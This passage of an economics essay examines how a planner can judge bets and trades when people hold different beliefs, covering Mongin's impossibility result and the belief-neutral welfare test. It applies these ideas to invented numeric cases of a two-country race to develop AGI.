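Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Mongin in 1995, proved that this extension of Harsanyi's theorem fails. Mongin gives two versions of his result, both assuming that people's beliefs and tastes vary enough. If a coherent planner must agree whenever everyone strictly prefers one option, it has to copy one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. If it must also agree whenever some people prefer an option and the rest are indifferent, no coherent planner is possible.

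Ann and Bill can show why. Suppose Ann can make an investment that gains her $1 if oil is expensive, loses her $1 if it is cheap, and doesn't affect Bill. Ann expects to gain 33 cents and Bill doesn't mind, so a planner who respects unanimity must approve. If the planner puts the chance of expensive oil at p and gives Ann's utility a weight of a₁, it values the investment at

a₁[p − (1 − p)] = a₁(2p − 1).

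With a positive weight, this is above zero only if p is above one half.

Bill has the opposite investment, which gains him $1 if oil is cheap, loses him $1 if it is expensive, and doesn't affect Ann. Bill also expects to gain 33 cents, so the planner must approve this investment too. The planner values it at a₂(1 − 2p), which is above zero only if p is *below* one half. No value of p satisfies both conditions. To follow every agreement, the planner would have to use Ann's probabilities for Ann's payoffs and Bill's probabilities for Bill's.

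The planner could give Bill a weight of zero and adopt Ann's probability. It would then agree with every strict preference that Ann and Bill share, but only because it always agrees with Ann. Or it could give up coherence and add up what each person expects using their own probability. In the oil bet, that planner would count $2.67 when there is only $2. The total of 76 for the two-country race, which neither country believed, is the same kind of sum.

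### Averaging the beliefs

According to Mongin, most writers on the subject would keep coherence and give up the Pareto principle. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler keep part of the principle. They ask the planner to follow unanimous judgments only about options whose results have probabilities that everyone agrees on. More exactly, if everybody is indifferent between two such options, the planner must be indifferent too. They prove that a coherent planner meets this condition if and only if U₀ is a weighted sum of people's utilities and

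P₀ = v₁P₁ + … + vₙPₙ,

where the weights vᵢ add up to 1. So if one country puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and the other puts it at 10 percent, a planner who weights them equally uses 5.5 percent. The theorem doesn't say whether the weights should be equal, and a planner who trusted the first country three times as much would use 3.25 percent.

Averaging can also go wrong when people have private information. Mongin gives an example with an urn in which one ball in ten is white. Two people each privately draw a ball, look at it and put it back. An observer asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even, meaning zero or two. Someone who drew a white ball will say 10 percent, because the number is even only if the other person also drew a white ball. If both say 10 percent, the average is 10 percent, but the observer can work out that both drew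 white balls, so the number is certainly even.

*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a similar objection to the restricted Pareto condition, which can require a planner to contradict what everyone would prefer if they pooled their information. For example, if two AI companies have each run secret safety tests and found different dangers, the risk may be higher than either company's estimate.

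Perhaps the trouble comes from asking people for exact probabilities. In a model that Danan and colleagues published in 2016, each person has a set of probabilities and prefers one option to another only if it is better under every probability in the set. Nakamura explains in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2026) that a planner who respects unanimity can then use only probabilities that are in the set of every person to whom it gives weight. If one country considers a catastrophe probability of 1 to 6 percent possible and the other 4 to 10 percent, the planner can use 4 to 6 percent. If the first country's range stops at 3 percent, the ranges don't overlap and the planner has to ignore one of the countries.

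Nakamura extends the result to people who find some probabilities more plausible than others. Each person gives every probability p a score c(p), which is zero for the most plausible ones and higher for the rest. The person prefers f to g if

Σₛ p(s)u(f(s)) + c(p) ≥ Σₛ p(s)u(g(s))

for every p, so f can do somewhat worse than g under a probability the person finds implausible. If each person cares about some outcomes that don't matter to anyone else, the planner has to ignore someone unless there is a probability that *everyone* finds most plausible. Overlapping ranges are no longer enough. Two countries could both regard anything from 1 to 10 percent as possible, but if one found 4 percent most plausible and the other 5 percent, the planner could not give weight to both.

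### In defense of people's own beliefs

Some economists would rather keep the own-belief test. In *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, Duffie (2014) responds to proposals by Eric Posner and Glen Weyl to restrict purely speculative trade. He imagines two investors who know that they are trading only because their beliefs differ, and that no single probability would let them both expect a gain. They still want to trade, and nobody else will suffer. Duffie asks whether the state should stop them.

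Duffie finds the Pareto criterion more persuasive than any principle that would forbid a trade based on differing beliefs. He asks what would follow if society thought that one investor's beliefs were accurate and the other's were not. An investor who thinks a market is in a bubble disagrees with most other investors, so a rule against trading on unusual beliefs could stop that investor from acting on that view. Often nobody can test such beliefs against data.

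He also questions whether beliefs are really different from tastes. An economist who sees only people's choices can't always tell them apart. If P and Q are two probabilities that rule out the same events, then

E_Q[v(X)] = E_P[v(X)Z],

where Z is the ratio of Q to P in each state. In other words, someone with belief Q makes the same choices as someone with belief P who values money more in some states than in others. Ann, for example, would make the same bets if she agreed with Bill that expensive oil had a one-third chance, but valued a dollar four times as much when oil was expensive, perhaps because she has a long drive to work. Her bet would then be a kind of insurance, and most economists would approve of it.

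A later paper, *Regulation based on differences in beliefs*, defends the same position with a theorem about three conditions for a regulator. The regulator should not object to a trade between people with identical beliefs. If it allows several unrelated trades of that kind, it should allow them as a package. If it allows a package of two unrelated trades, it should allow each trade on its own. The only policy that meets all three conditions is to allow every trade.

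These are good reasons to be careful about banning bets, but whether people may do something is a separate question from whether it makes them better off. Mongin distinguishes the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that a people's joint decisions carry authority because the people made them. Efficiency concerns results, so someone can hold that Ann and Bill have every right to bet, or that two governments have the authority to race, without thinking that the bet or the race is efficient.

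Duffie's defense also applies only to trades that don't harm anyone else, because he sets third-party harm aside at the start. He notes that the Pareto criterion provides no basis for a recommendation when a trade based on different beliefs would hurt other people. An AI catastrophe would hurt a great many people who had no say in the race, so even if both racers want to race, that doesn't mean everyone at risk agrees.

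The argument that beliefs and tastes are inseparable has some force for AI races. In the RAND game, a country that puts the catastrophe probability at 1 percent and its own loss at 400 makes the same choices as one that puts the probability at 10 percent and its loss at 40, because the expected loss is 4 in both cases. The difference matters to a planner, because if the true probability is 10 percent, the first country is underestimating its expected loss by a factor of ten, while the second has made no mistake. But governments and companies also publish risk estimates and argue about the evidence for them, which can help an analyst distinguish a country that thinks disaster is unlikely from one that cares less about it.

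Duffie's worry about unusual beliefs is a good reason for a planner not to impose its own estimate. It matters less when every estimate leads to the same conclusion. If two people bet on what is inside a pillow and cut it open to find out, they ruin the pillow whoever is right. In the duel, if the first man wins with probability p, the two men's expected payoffs add up to

[p − 5(1 − p)] + [(1 − p) − 5p] = −4

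for every value of p. A planner who counts both men equally can object to the duel without knowing which of them is the better shot.

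## How can a planner judge without deciding whose belief is right?

The objection to the duel holds whichever man is the better shot. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, built a general test on this reasoning. Under their belief-neutral test, an outcome is inefficient if it is inefficient under every reasonable belief. The planner applies each belief in turn to all the parties.

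### The pillow bet

Their main example is a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, about the filling of a pillow. Joe is 90 percent sure it is natural down, and Bob is 90 percent sure it is artificial. The loser will pay the winner $100. They can settle the question only by cutting the pillow open, which ruins it, so they agree that the winner will buy a new one for $50.

By his own estimate, each man has a 90 percent chance of ending up $50 ahead and a 10 percent chance of losing $100. He therefore expects to gain

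0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35 dollars.

Both men want to bet, so the bet passes the own-belief Pareto test.

Now suppose a planner evaluates the bet for both men with a single probability, p, that the filling is natural. Joe's expected gain is 150p − 100 dollars and Bob's is 50 − 150p. These add up to −50 dollars whatever p is, a loss equal to the price of the pillow.

| Chance that the filling is natural | Joe's expected gain | Bob's expected gain | Total | Payment that would leave both better off than the bet |
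|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (Joe's belief) | 35 | −85 | −50 | Bob pays Joe 80 |
| 50% | −25 | −25 | −50 | None needed |
| 10% (Bob's belief) | −85 | 35 | −50 | Joe pays Bob 80 |

According to Joe's belief, he gains $35 by imposing an expected loss of $85 on Bob. According to Bob's belief, Bob gains $35 and Joe has the expected loss of $85. Brunnermeier and colleagues describe this loss as an externality, although one of the three objects to using that word for a harm that the other person doesn't expect. In their 2012 draft, they add that bargaining can't remove it, even if bargaining costs nothing, because each man already thinks he has a good deal.

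Both beliefs can imply a loss even if its size differs between them. Suppose a new pillow costs $50 if the old one was natural and $20 if it was artificial. Joe and Bob's combined expected loss is then $47 under Joe's belief and $23 under Bob's.

### Comparing totals

In the basic version of the test, the reasonable beliefs are all the weighted averages of the parties' own beliefs:

Pₕ = h₁P₁ + … + hₙPₙ,

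where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. For the pillow, this means every probability from 10 to 90 percent. The planner of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler also averages people's beliefs, but has to settle on one average. The belief-neutral planner tries them all.

There are two ways to apply the test. The first, Definition 1 in the paper, uses a social welfare function. Let λᵢ be the weight that the planner puts on person i's utility, and let Eₕ be the expected value according to the belief Pₕ. Outcome x is "belief-neutral superior" to outcome y if

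Σᵢ λᵢEₕ[uᵢ(x)] ≥ Σᵢ λᵢEₕ[uᵢ(y)]

for every reasonable belief, and the left side is strictly larger for at least one. If the planner weights Joe and Bob equally and measures their utility in dollars, not betting is superior to betting by 50 under every belief.

When the parties disagree about a single event, the planner only has to check each party's belief. The expected total under a weighted average of the two beliefs is the same weighted average of the two expected totals. So if not betting is better under both Joe's belief and Bob's, it is also better under every belief in between.

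The drawback of this version is that the planner has to choose the weights. Suppose the planner counts a dollar for Joe as much as three dollars for Bob. According to Joe's belief, the bet is then worth 3 × 35 − 85 = 20, so it is better than not betting. According to Bob's belief, it is worth 3 × (−85) + 35 = −220, so it is worse. Because the two results conflict, the test ranks neither outcome above the other.

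The test also gives no result for the oil bet between Ann and Bill, who don't mind risk, because they have $2 between them whether they bet or not. If they disliked risk, the bet would lower their total utility even though their total wealth stayed the same. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their wealth and each bets 50 cents of their dollar. Each expects a utility of 1.05 from the bet, compared with 1 without it. But whatever happens to the price of oil, one of them ends up with $1.50 and the other with 50 cents, so their utilities add up to 1.93 instead of 2.

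Trades between people who disagree can also pass the test. Two people whose risks offset each other can trade to insure themselves. Brunnermeier and colleagues find that such trading is belief-neutral superior to no trading when the risks are large and the disagreement is small, even though the disagreement leads people to trade more than they need to for insurance.

The verdict depends on which options the planner compares. If Joe and Bob combined their bet with an unrelated deal worth $60 to them, the package would gain them $10 under every belief, so it would be superior to doing nothing, although the bet alone would still fail. Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, point out that the test breaks one of their conditions for consistent regulation, that a regulator who allows a package of two unrelated trades should allow each trade on its own.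 The planner can avoid this problem here by also comparing the package with the deal alone, since the deal alone is $50 better.

### Finding a better alternative under each belief

The second way to apply the test, Definition 2, does not require fixed weights. An outcome is "belief-neutral Pareto inefficient" if, under every reasonable belief, some feasible alternative makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The alternative can differ from belief to belief. An outcome is "belief-neutral Pareto efficient" if no such alternative exists under any reasonable belief. Some outcomes are neither, because such an alternative exists under some reasonable beliefs but not others.

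According to Joe's belief, both men would do better if they left the pillow alone and Bob paid Joe $80. Joe would get $80 instead of an expected $35, and Bob would lose $80 instead of an expected $85. According to Bob's belief, both would do better than with the bet if Joe paid Bob $80. More generally, replacing the bet with a payment of 100(2p − 1) dollars from Bob to Joe improves Joe's position by 50p dollars and Bob's by 50(1 − p) dollars. (If the amount is negative, Joe pays Bob.) The bet is therefore inefficient under every reasonable belief. Leaving the pillow alone with no payment is efficient under every belief, because any payment would only move money from one man to the other.

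Proposition 1 connects the two versions. It applies a standard result of welfare economics to each belief separately. An outcome x is belief-neutral Pareto efficient if and only if, for every reasonable belief, there are positive weights λᵢ for which x gives the largest possible value of

Σᵢ λᵢEₕ[uᵢ(x)].

An outcome is belief-neutral Pareto inefficient if and only if, under every reasonable belief, no set of weights on people's welfare makes it the planner's best option. A planner who counts Joe's dollars three times and uses Joe's belief prefers the bet, worth 20, to no bet. But if Bob simply paid Joe $80, the result would be worth 3 × 80 − 80 = 160. The bet is never the best option, however much the planner favors one of the men.

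A drawback of this version is that it may need payments between the parties. If Joe and Bob couldn't pay each other, the only alternative would be not to bet. Both would be better off not betting if p were between one third and two thirds. But under Joe's belief, he would lose an expected $35 by calling off the bet. Neither option would Pareto-dominate the other under that belief, so the bet would no longer be belief-neutral Pareto inefficient. Rival states with no practical way to compensate each other could be in the same position.

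Even when payments are possible, the parties may not agree to them. Bob expects to win $35 from the bet, so he has no reason to pay Joe $80 to avoid it. The payments show only that the bet wastes something. A planner deciding what the men should do instead of betting can't choose a payment without choosing a belief. Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest looking for an outcome that is efficient under every reasonable belief. In this case, the men would leave the pillow alone and neither would pay the other.

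### The poisonous pillow

The test can rank the bet because both beliefs imply a loss. Brunnermeier and colleagues then change the example so that only one of them does. Joe is still 90 percent sure that the filling is harmless, but Bob is now 90 percent sure that it is poisonous. If Joe is right, the bet wastes a $50 pillow, as before. If Bob is right, cutting the pillow open takes a dangerous object out of use, which is worth $100, and nobody has to replace the pillow.

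Let r be the chance that the pillow is poisonous. The $100 stake still cancels out, so the total expected gain is

100r − 50(1 − r) = 150r − 50 dollars.

If Joe thinks the chance of poison is 10 percent, the bet produces a loss of $35 under his belief and a gain of $85 under Bob's. With equal weights on the two men, the bet is neither superior nor inferior to leaving the pillow alone, so the test cannot rank the two options. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the planner not to intervene in such a case.

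The total is zero when r is one third. The test gives no verdict because Joe's estimate is below this break-even value and Bob's is above it. If the two estimates had been 10 and 30 percent, both would have implied a loss and the planner could have objected to the bet, whereas with estimates of 40 and 90 percent the planner could have approved it. So the test can give a verdict even when the disagreement is large. It can also fail to give one when the disagreement is small, as with estimates of 32 and 35 percent, which are on opposite sides of the break-even value.

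*Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) starts from experts' disagreement about AI, which some expect to improve medicine and others fear could cause human extinction. Mudekereza notes that the belief-neutral test leaves some policies unranked, and proposes a criterion that ranks them all, for a planner who worries that everyone's model of the world is somewhat wrong. But Mudekereza proves that, under one version of the Pareto principle, such a planner adopts one person's belief instead of combining everyone's, so the planner gets a complete ranking only by taking a side.

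Mudekereza's planner also distrusts averages. If one expert's model implies that AI is safe and another's that it is deadly, their average may not correspond to any theory of how AI works. This is a reasonable objection to relying on a single average, but it does not affect the belief-neutral comparison of totals for a single event, where the parties' own beliefs already determine the result.

### Drivers who expect others to crash

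In the pillow bet, each man's gain comes at the other's expense. Brunnermeier and colleagues use seat belts to show that the test can also apply when nobody harms anyone else. Each driver in their model knows how many accidents there will be, but is certain they will all happen to other people.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 drivers will have an accident. An accident costs a driver without a seat belt $10,000. Wearing a belt prevents all of that damage but causes $100 worth of inconvenience. Every driver expects to be safe, so nobody wears a belt, and the accidents cost 50 × $10,000 = $500,000 in total. If a law makes everyone wear one, the total cost is 1,000 × $100 = $100,000.

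The drivers disagree about who will crash, but each driver's belief implies 50 accidents, and so does every average of their beliefs. The law is therefore belief-neutral superior to leaving the choice to the drivers. In general, this is true if

c < μd,

where c is the inconvenience of a belt, d is the damage from an accident and μ is the share of drivers who will have one. Every driver regards their own belt as a waste of $100, but the same driver's belief implies that the law saves $400,000 overall.

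The law can pass this version of the test without being perfect. No outcome in the example is efficient under every belief, because it would be cheaper still if only the 50 drivers who were going to crash wore belts, and the drivers disagree about who they are. The planner can still show that, under each belief, compulsory belts combined with suitable payments between drivers are better for everyone than no law.

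The result depends on the drivers agreeing about the total number of accidents. Here, the law does more good than harm if more than 1 percent of drivers have accidents. If some drivers put the accident rate at 0.5 percent and others at 5 percent, the test would give no answer, as in the case of the poisonous pillow. Brunnermeier and colleagues apply the same reasoning to banks that agree on how often losses occur but each expect the losses to hit their competitors. A rule that makes every bank hold more capital can then be belief-neutral superior to no rule.

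### Knowing that beliefs are distorted

In all these examples, the planner ignores the gains people expect based on their own estimates. Brunnermeier and colleagues justify this by assuming that the planner is sure some of the beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence, but doesn't know which probability is correct. That is why the planner has to try a whole set of beliefs.

The first assumption needs evidence. Joe and Bob might have bet for fun, and the fun could be worth more to them than a pillow. Brunnermeier and colleagues say that a planner could find out by asking them, and argue that if each man bet because he expected to win, at least one was overconfident.

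A planner can also look for evidence of distorted beliefs in psychology or neuroscience, or rule out other explanations for what people do. For instance, many people invest heavily in their own employer or in companies close to their line of work, and tend to lose money on these investments. They can't be doing it to reduce risk, because that would mean investing in companies that might do well when their own industry does badly. They also can't have useful inside knowledge, because then they would make money on average. The remaining explanation is that their beliefs are distorted.

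This method needs a record of many similar decisions with known results. Traders have one, but governments that estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe don't. An analyst might still find signs of distortion, for example if each of two rivals gave itself an 80 percent chance of winning a race that only one could win. But if one government puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent and the other puts it at 10 percent, the analyst can't tell from that difference which of them, if either, has reasoned badly.

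Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that the test is paternalistic, but they call it "collective paternalism" because it detects only losses that come from disagreement within a group. Someone who puts all their savings into one company's shares may be making a mistake, but a planner can't use the test to identify it without taking a position on how the company will do. In slides from 2012, they explain that this person is in effect betting against nature, whose gains and losses are not part of social welfare.

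The test can also miss mistakes that everyone shares. If two governments put the chance of catastrophe at 1 and 2 percent when it is really 20 percent, every average of their beliefs is far too low. A planner with good evidence for a higher figure can add it to the reasonable beliefs, and can exclude a belief that the evidence rules out, even if one of the parties holds it. For the pillow bet, the planner could add every possible probability without changing the verdict. In other cases, adding beliefs changes the kind of judgment the planner makes. The amount people invest in a project can look wasteful under a belief outside their range, even if they all agree about it.

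### Honest disagreement

Two people can disagree without either being biased. Brunnermeier and colleagues list two other sources of disagreement, private information and different prior beliefs (the beliefs people hold before they see any evidence).

They mostly set private information aside because of the no-trade theorem, which implies that rational people with the same prior can't openly disagree, or trade with each other, just because they have seen different evidence. Each would treat the other's view as evidence and change their own. In Mongin's urn example, the two people would realize that the number of white balls is even as soon as they heard each other's answers. The test assumes that people know each other's beliefs in this way. AI developers with secret safety results may not know each other's beliefs, and then every average of those beliefs could be wrong.

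Different priors are harder to dismiss. Stephen Morris, in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), asks why economists readily accept that people have their own utility functions but resist the idea of their having their own probabilities. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that priors probably depend on a person's background and experience, and cite Morris for the view that rational people can have different priors. They leave these differences out of their analysis and focus on distortions in how people respond to evidence.

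Their 2012 draft explains how a planner could allow for differences in priors that reflect people's preferences. It uses the same identity as Duffie, which turns a difference in beliefs into a difference in tastes. Suppose the planner thinks that the two fillings are equally likely. Joe's 90 percent could then mean that he values a dollar at 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 if the filling is natural and at 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 if it is artificial. The bet is worth

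0.5 × 1.8 × 50 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 35

to Joe, and by the same calculation it is worth 35 to Bob. The total is now 70 instead of −50, so the planner should approve of the bet. Brunnermeier and colleagues therefore assume that any such preferences are already part of people's utility functions, and treat the disagreement that remains as distortion.

Duffie sees no good reason for a planner to treat two nearly identical cases so differently. If someone's choices exactly match those of a person with an unusual probability, the planner may overrule them. If the match is very close but not exact, the planner has to treat the choices as an unusual taste and respect them. A tiny change in someone's preferences could therefore reverse the policy.

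This objection is strongest when a planner sees only what people choose. Joe and Bob also said what they thought was in the pillow, and a pillow's filling is a matter of fact. A planner can accept that both men believe what they say and that neither has reasoned badly, and still point out that their bet wouldn't be worth the price of a pillow under any probability they could share. But without assuming that beliefs are distorted, the planner can't explain why the $35 each man expects to gain should count for nothing. The no-betting Pareto test of Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, by contrast, still gives weight to what people want by their own beliefs.

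## What does the belief-neutral test say about a race between two powers?

The two-country game of Abraham and colleagues is simple enough to put through the belief-neutral test by hand. All the numbers in the four cases below are invented, including the two sides' beliefs. As before, the side that develops AGI first gets 100, the other gets 20, and a catastrophe would cost each side 400. Mutual care gives each side an even chance of coming first, which is worth 60 to each, or 120 in total. If both accelerate, still at even odds, and the catastrophe probability is q, each side gets

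60 − 400q

and the total is 120 − 800q.

The planner counts the two sides equally and works out the total twice, once with each side's belief. As with the pillow bet, the beliefs in between need no separate check.

### Case 1: The sides disagree only about the danger

Suppose side 1 puts q at 2 percent, side 2 puts it at 30 percent, and each knows the other's view.

Side 1 puts q below 6 percent, so it accelerates whatever it expects side 2 to do. Side 2 would rather both were careful, but it can see that side 1 will accelerate. Staying careful alone is worth −84 to side 2 and accelerating is worth −60, so it accelerates too.

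By their own estimates, side 1 gets 52 from the race and side 2 gets −60, while each would get 60 from mutual care. Both prefer mutual care, so the race fails the own-belief Pareto test. It also fails the belief-neutral test, because the total from the race is 104 under side 1's belief and −120 under side 2's, compared with 120 for mutual care. Under any common belief, the two sides bear the loss equally, so mutual care is better for each of them without any payment between them.

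*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that resembles this case. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. An outsider who believed both men could call the race between their companies inefficient without asking either for his probability of catastrophe.

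The disagreement does affect how much each side would give up to end the race. Side 1 thinks the race leaves it worse off by 8, and side 2 thinks it is worse off by 120. These amounts matter when an agreement needs monitoring, as it does in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models an agreement on restraint between the United States and China. In the model, both countries gain from restraint, but each is tempted to advance in secret. The agreement can hold if each country gains at least as much from restraint as it would cost to monitor closely enough to discourage cheating. If inspections cost each side 10 in Case 1, side 1 would rather race than pay for them.

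Inspection costs can also change the verdict. If inspections cost each side 10, mutual care is worth only 100 in total. The race is worth 104 under side 1's belief and −120 under side 2's, so the belief-neutral test ranks neither outcome above the other. Yet both sides would accept a deal in which side 2 paid for all the inspections. Side 1 would get 60 instead of the 52 it expects from the race, and side 2 would get 40 instead of −60.

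### Case 2: Each side expects to win

Now suppose that each side thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning an all-out race. Side 1 puts the catastrophe probability at 2 percent and side 2 puts it at 5 percent. Leaving catastrophe aside, each side values the race at

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84.

Side 1 subtracts 8 for the danger and gets 76, while Side 2 subtracts 20 and gets 64. Both figures are above 60, so both sides prefer the race to mutual care, and the race passes the own-belief Pareto test.

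The two values add up to 140, although the sides would have only 120 between them even if AGI were perfectly safe. To see what the race is worth under a common belief, let p be side 1's chance of winning. Side 1 then gets 20 + 80p − 400q and side 2 gets 100 − 80p − 400q. The total is

120 − 800q,

and p has dropped out. The race therefore costs the two sides 16 under side 1's belief, 40 under side 2's, and something in between under any average of the two. It fails the test whichever side is really ahead. As in the original game, the break-even probability is zero.

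Case 2 depends on the assumption that mutual care gives the two sides even odds. If each side thought it also had an 80 percent chance of winning a *careful* contest, each would value mutual care at 84 and neither would want the race. So the case describes rivals who think speed is their strength, or who expect to lose their lead under an agreement.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that restraint by everyone would Pareto-dominate a race, but concedes that an actor who expects to win might prefer to race for enormous gains rather than accept limited or shared ones. It replies that nobody knows for certain who will win, so even the current leaders should expect to lose from racing. But a side doesn't need certainty to prefer the race. In Case 2, side 1 prefers it if its chance of winning is above 60 percent, and side 2 if its own chance is above 75 percent. A better reply is that the two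 sides' chances of winning can't add up to 160 percent.

Two powers could both be this confident at the same time. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals are likely to reach different conclusions about the balance of power. They warn that two states could go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning, and the same could be true of a race to AGI. They quote President Donald Trump's claim that "we are leading China, and all others".

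The evidence that both sides are confident is thin, however. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence. A president's boast is different from a probability estimate, and many Americans don't share his view. Pew Research Center's *What Americans Think About the Global AI Race* found that 36 percent of Americans think China is more advanced in developing AI, while 12 percent think the United States is. A Gallup poll covered in Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) found that only 15 percent were confident their country would have the most advanced AI in ten years.

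A side that is confident of winning also doesn't always prefer to race. In this game, a side that gives itself an 80 percent chance of winning prefers the race only if it puts q below 6 percent, because the 24 it gains from better odds must exceed an expected loss of 400q. In one scenario from Roussel and colleagues, the frontrunner pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the laggard keeps racing to close the gap.

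### Who pays whom?

The comparison of totals in Case 2 depends on counting the two sides equally. The other version of the belief-neutral test, which checks for a better alternative under each belief, doesn't. Its result in a race depends on how the two sides could divide the total of 120 they get when both are careful.

| Belief applied to both sides | Race: side 1 gets | Race: side 2 gets | Total | A split of mutual care that is better for both |
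|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side 1's: side 1 wins with 80%, q is 2% | 76 | 28 | 104 | 84 / 36 |
| Halfway: even odds, q is 3.5% | 46 | 46 | 92 | 60 / 60 |
| Side 2's: side 1 wins with 20%, q is 5% | 16 | 64 | 80 | 36 / 84 |

Under side 1's belief, an equal split of the payoff from mutual care would leave side 1 worse off than the race, with 60 instead of 76. A split of 84 to 36 would give each side 8 more than the race. Under side 2's belief, the split has to favor side 2. The equal split is better for both sides only under the more moderate averages, which give side 1 between about a 27 and a 64 percent chance of winning. If the sides can pay each other, some split is better for both than the race under every belief, so the race is inefficient by this version of the test too.

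The 84 and 36 are what the sides would get from careful development in which side 1 had an 80 percent chance of coming first, the same odds as in the race but without its danger. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, makes a similar argument about wars that both sides want. Many scholars regarded such wars as efficient, on the grounds that neither side could have found a settlement it liked better. Fearon replies that a war in which both sides suffer any loss is inefficient in hindsight, because both would have been better off with the same final result and no fighting.

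The sides in Case 2 still can't agree on a split, because side 1 won't accept less than 76 and side 2 won't accept less than 64, which together is 20 more than mutual care can provide. The problem would disappear if they argued about the odds until their estimates matched, but Fearon explains why they might not. Each government knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't and has a reason to exaggerate to get a better deal, so neither can simply believe what the other says.

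He also describes commitment problems, in which a state turns down a good bargain because it expects the other state to break it. An AI agreement could easily have this problem. If side 1 developed AGI first and owed side 2 a share of the proceeds, side 2 might have no way to collect. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) considers joint ownership of a powerful AI system as an alternative to a race between two nations. The nations would still have to agree on what the system should do, and if they couldn't, each might prefer to build its own.

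If no payment is possible and the only alternative to the race is 60 for each side, the second version of the test no longer shows that the race is inefficient, because mutual care makes side 1 worse off under side 1's belief. The race still fails the comparison of totals, but that result now depends on how the two sides are weighted. Under side 1's belief, calling off the race lowers side 1's expected payoff by 16 and raises side 2's by 32. A planner who gave side 1 more than twice the weight of side 2 would therefore favor the race under that belief and oppose it under side 2's, so the test would be inconclusive.

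Case 2 resembles a model of stock-market bubbles in the paper by Brunnermeier and colleagues. In that model, two investors own a firm, and each hopes to sell shares to the other later at an inflated price. This hope pushes up the share price today, and the firm invests too much because it tries to maximize its market value. Each investor can see that the extra investment reduces what the firm will eventually be worth, but expects the other to bear the loss. Similarly, each side in Case 2 knows that the race is dangerous, but expects its rival to be left with the smaller prize.

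### Case 3: Speed also brings benefits

So far, racing has produced danger and nothing else that mutual care lacks. A faster pace could also bring new medicines or economic growth sooner. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, for instance, two firms that advance equally both earn more. Suppose, then, that acceleration brings benefits forward and that this is worth 30 to each side. Both sides again expect even odds, so the race is worth

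60 + 30 − 400q = 90 − 400q

to each of them. It has the same value as mutual care when 90 − 400q = 60, which gives a break-even probability of

q* = 30/400 = 7.5 percent.

More generally, if each side gains b from speed and loses L in a catastrophe, q* = b/L. If the sides' gains or losses differ, the planner divides the total gain by the total loss.

The belief-neutral test now depends on where the two estimates lie in relation to 7.5 percent.

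| Side 1's q | Side 2's q | Race total under side 1's belief | Race total under side 2's belief | Result (mutual care is worth 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 100 | −60 | Mutual care is better |
| 1% | 5% | 172 | 140 | The race is better |
| 2% | 30% | 164 | −60 | Silent |

In the first row, one side thinks the danger is three times as great as the other does, but the planner doesn't have to decide who is right. In the second, the planner can approve of the race, again without deciding who is right. In the third, the two sides together gain 44 from the race under one belief and lose 180 under the other, so the test gives no verdict. As with the poisonous pillow, there would also be no verdict with estimates as close as 7 and 8 percent, which give totals of 124 and 116.

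The break-even probability is only as reliable as the numbers used to calculate it. If a catastrophe would also wipe out the earlier benefits, worth 30, q* would fall to 30/430, or about 7 percent. If mutual care required inspections that cost each side 10, q* would rise to 40/400, or 10 percent.

The sides may also disagree about the benefits, and this may be linked to their disagreement about the danger. Rendall and colleagues mention skeptics who expect slow procurement and production to hold back even brilliant ideas, while others foresee a century of technological progress in a decade. Suppose side 1 is a skeptic. It thinks speed is worth only 2 and puts q at 1 percent, so it values the race at 60 + 2 − 4 = 58. Side 2 expects AI to transform everything, for better or worse. It thinks speed is worth 100 and puts q at 30 percent, so it values the race at 60 + 100 − 120 = 40.

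Side 1's break-even probability is 0.5 percent and side 2's is 25 percent. Each side's estimate of the danger, q, is above its own break-even value, so mutual care is better under both beliefs. An analyst who knew only the two estimates and used 7.5 percent as the break-even value for both sides would wrongly conclude that the test gives no verdict.

### Case 4: Each side trusts only its own AI

In the first three cases, the danger was the same whoever won. But developers often think their own AI would be safer than a rival's. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes developers who might be overconfident about the safety of their own systems. It also describes some who might release a system that failed their own standards because they expected a competitor to release something worse.

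Trusting one's own technology is different from wanting one's own side to win for political reasons. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both say that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI before authoritarian ones. That is mainly a view about who should hold power. In this game, it affects how much better winning is than losing, while trust in one's own technology affects the probability of catastrophe.

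Suppose the benefit is still 30, as in Case 3, and each side thinks that its own AI has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 30 percent chance. Side 1 expects 100 + 30 − 8 = 122 if it wins and 20 + 30 − 120 = −70 if side 2 wins. Side 2 sees the race the same way with the roles reversed, so each side thinks its own victory would be both safer and more profitable.

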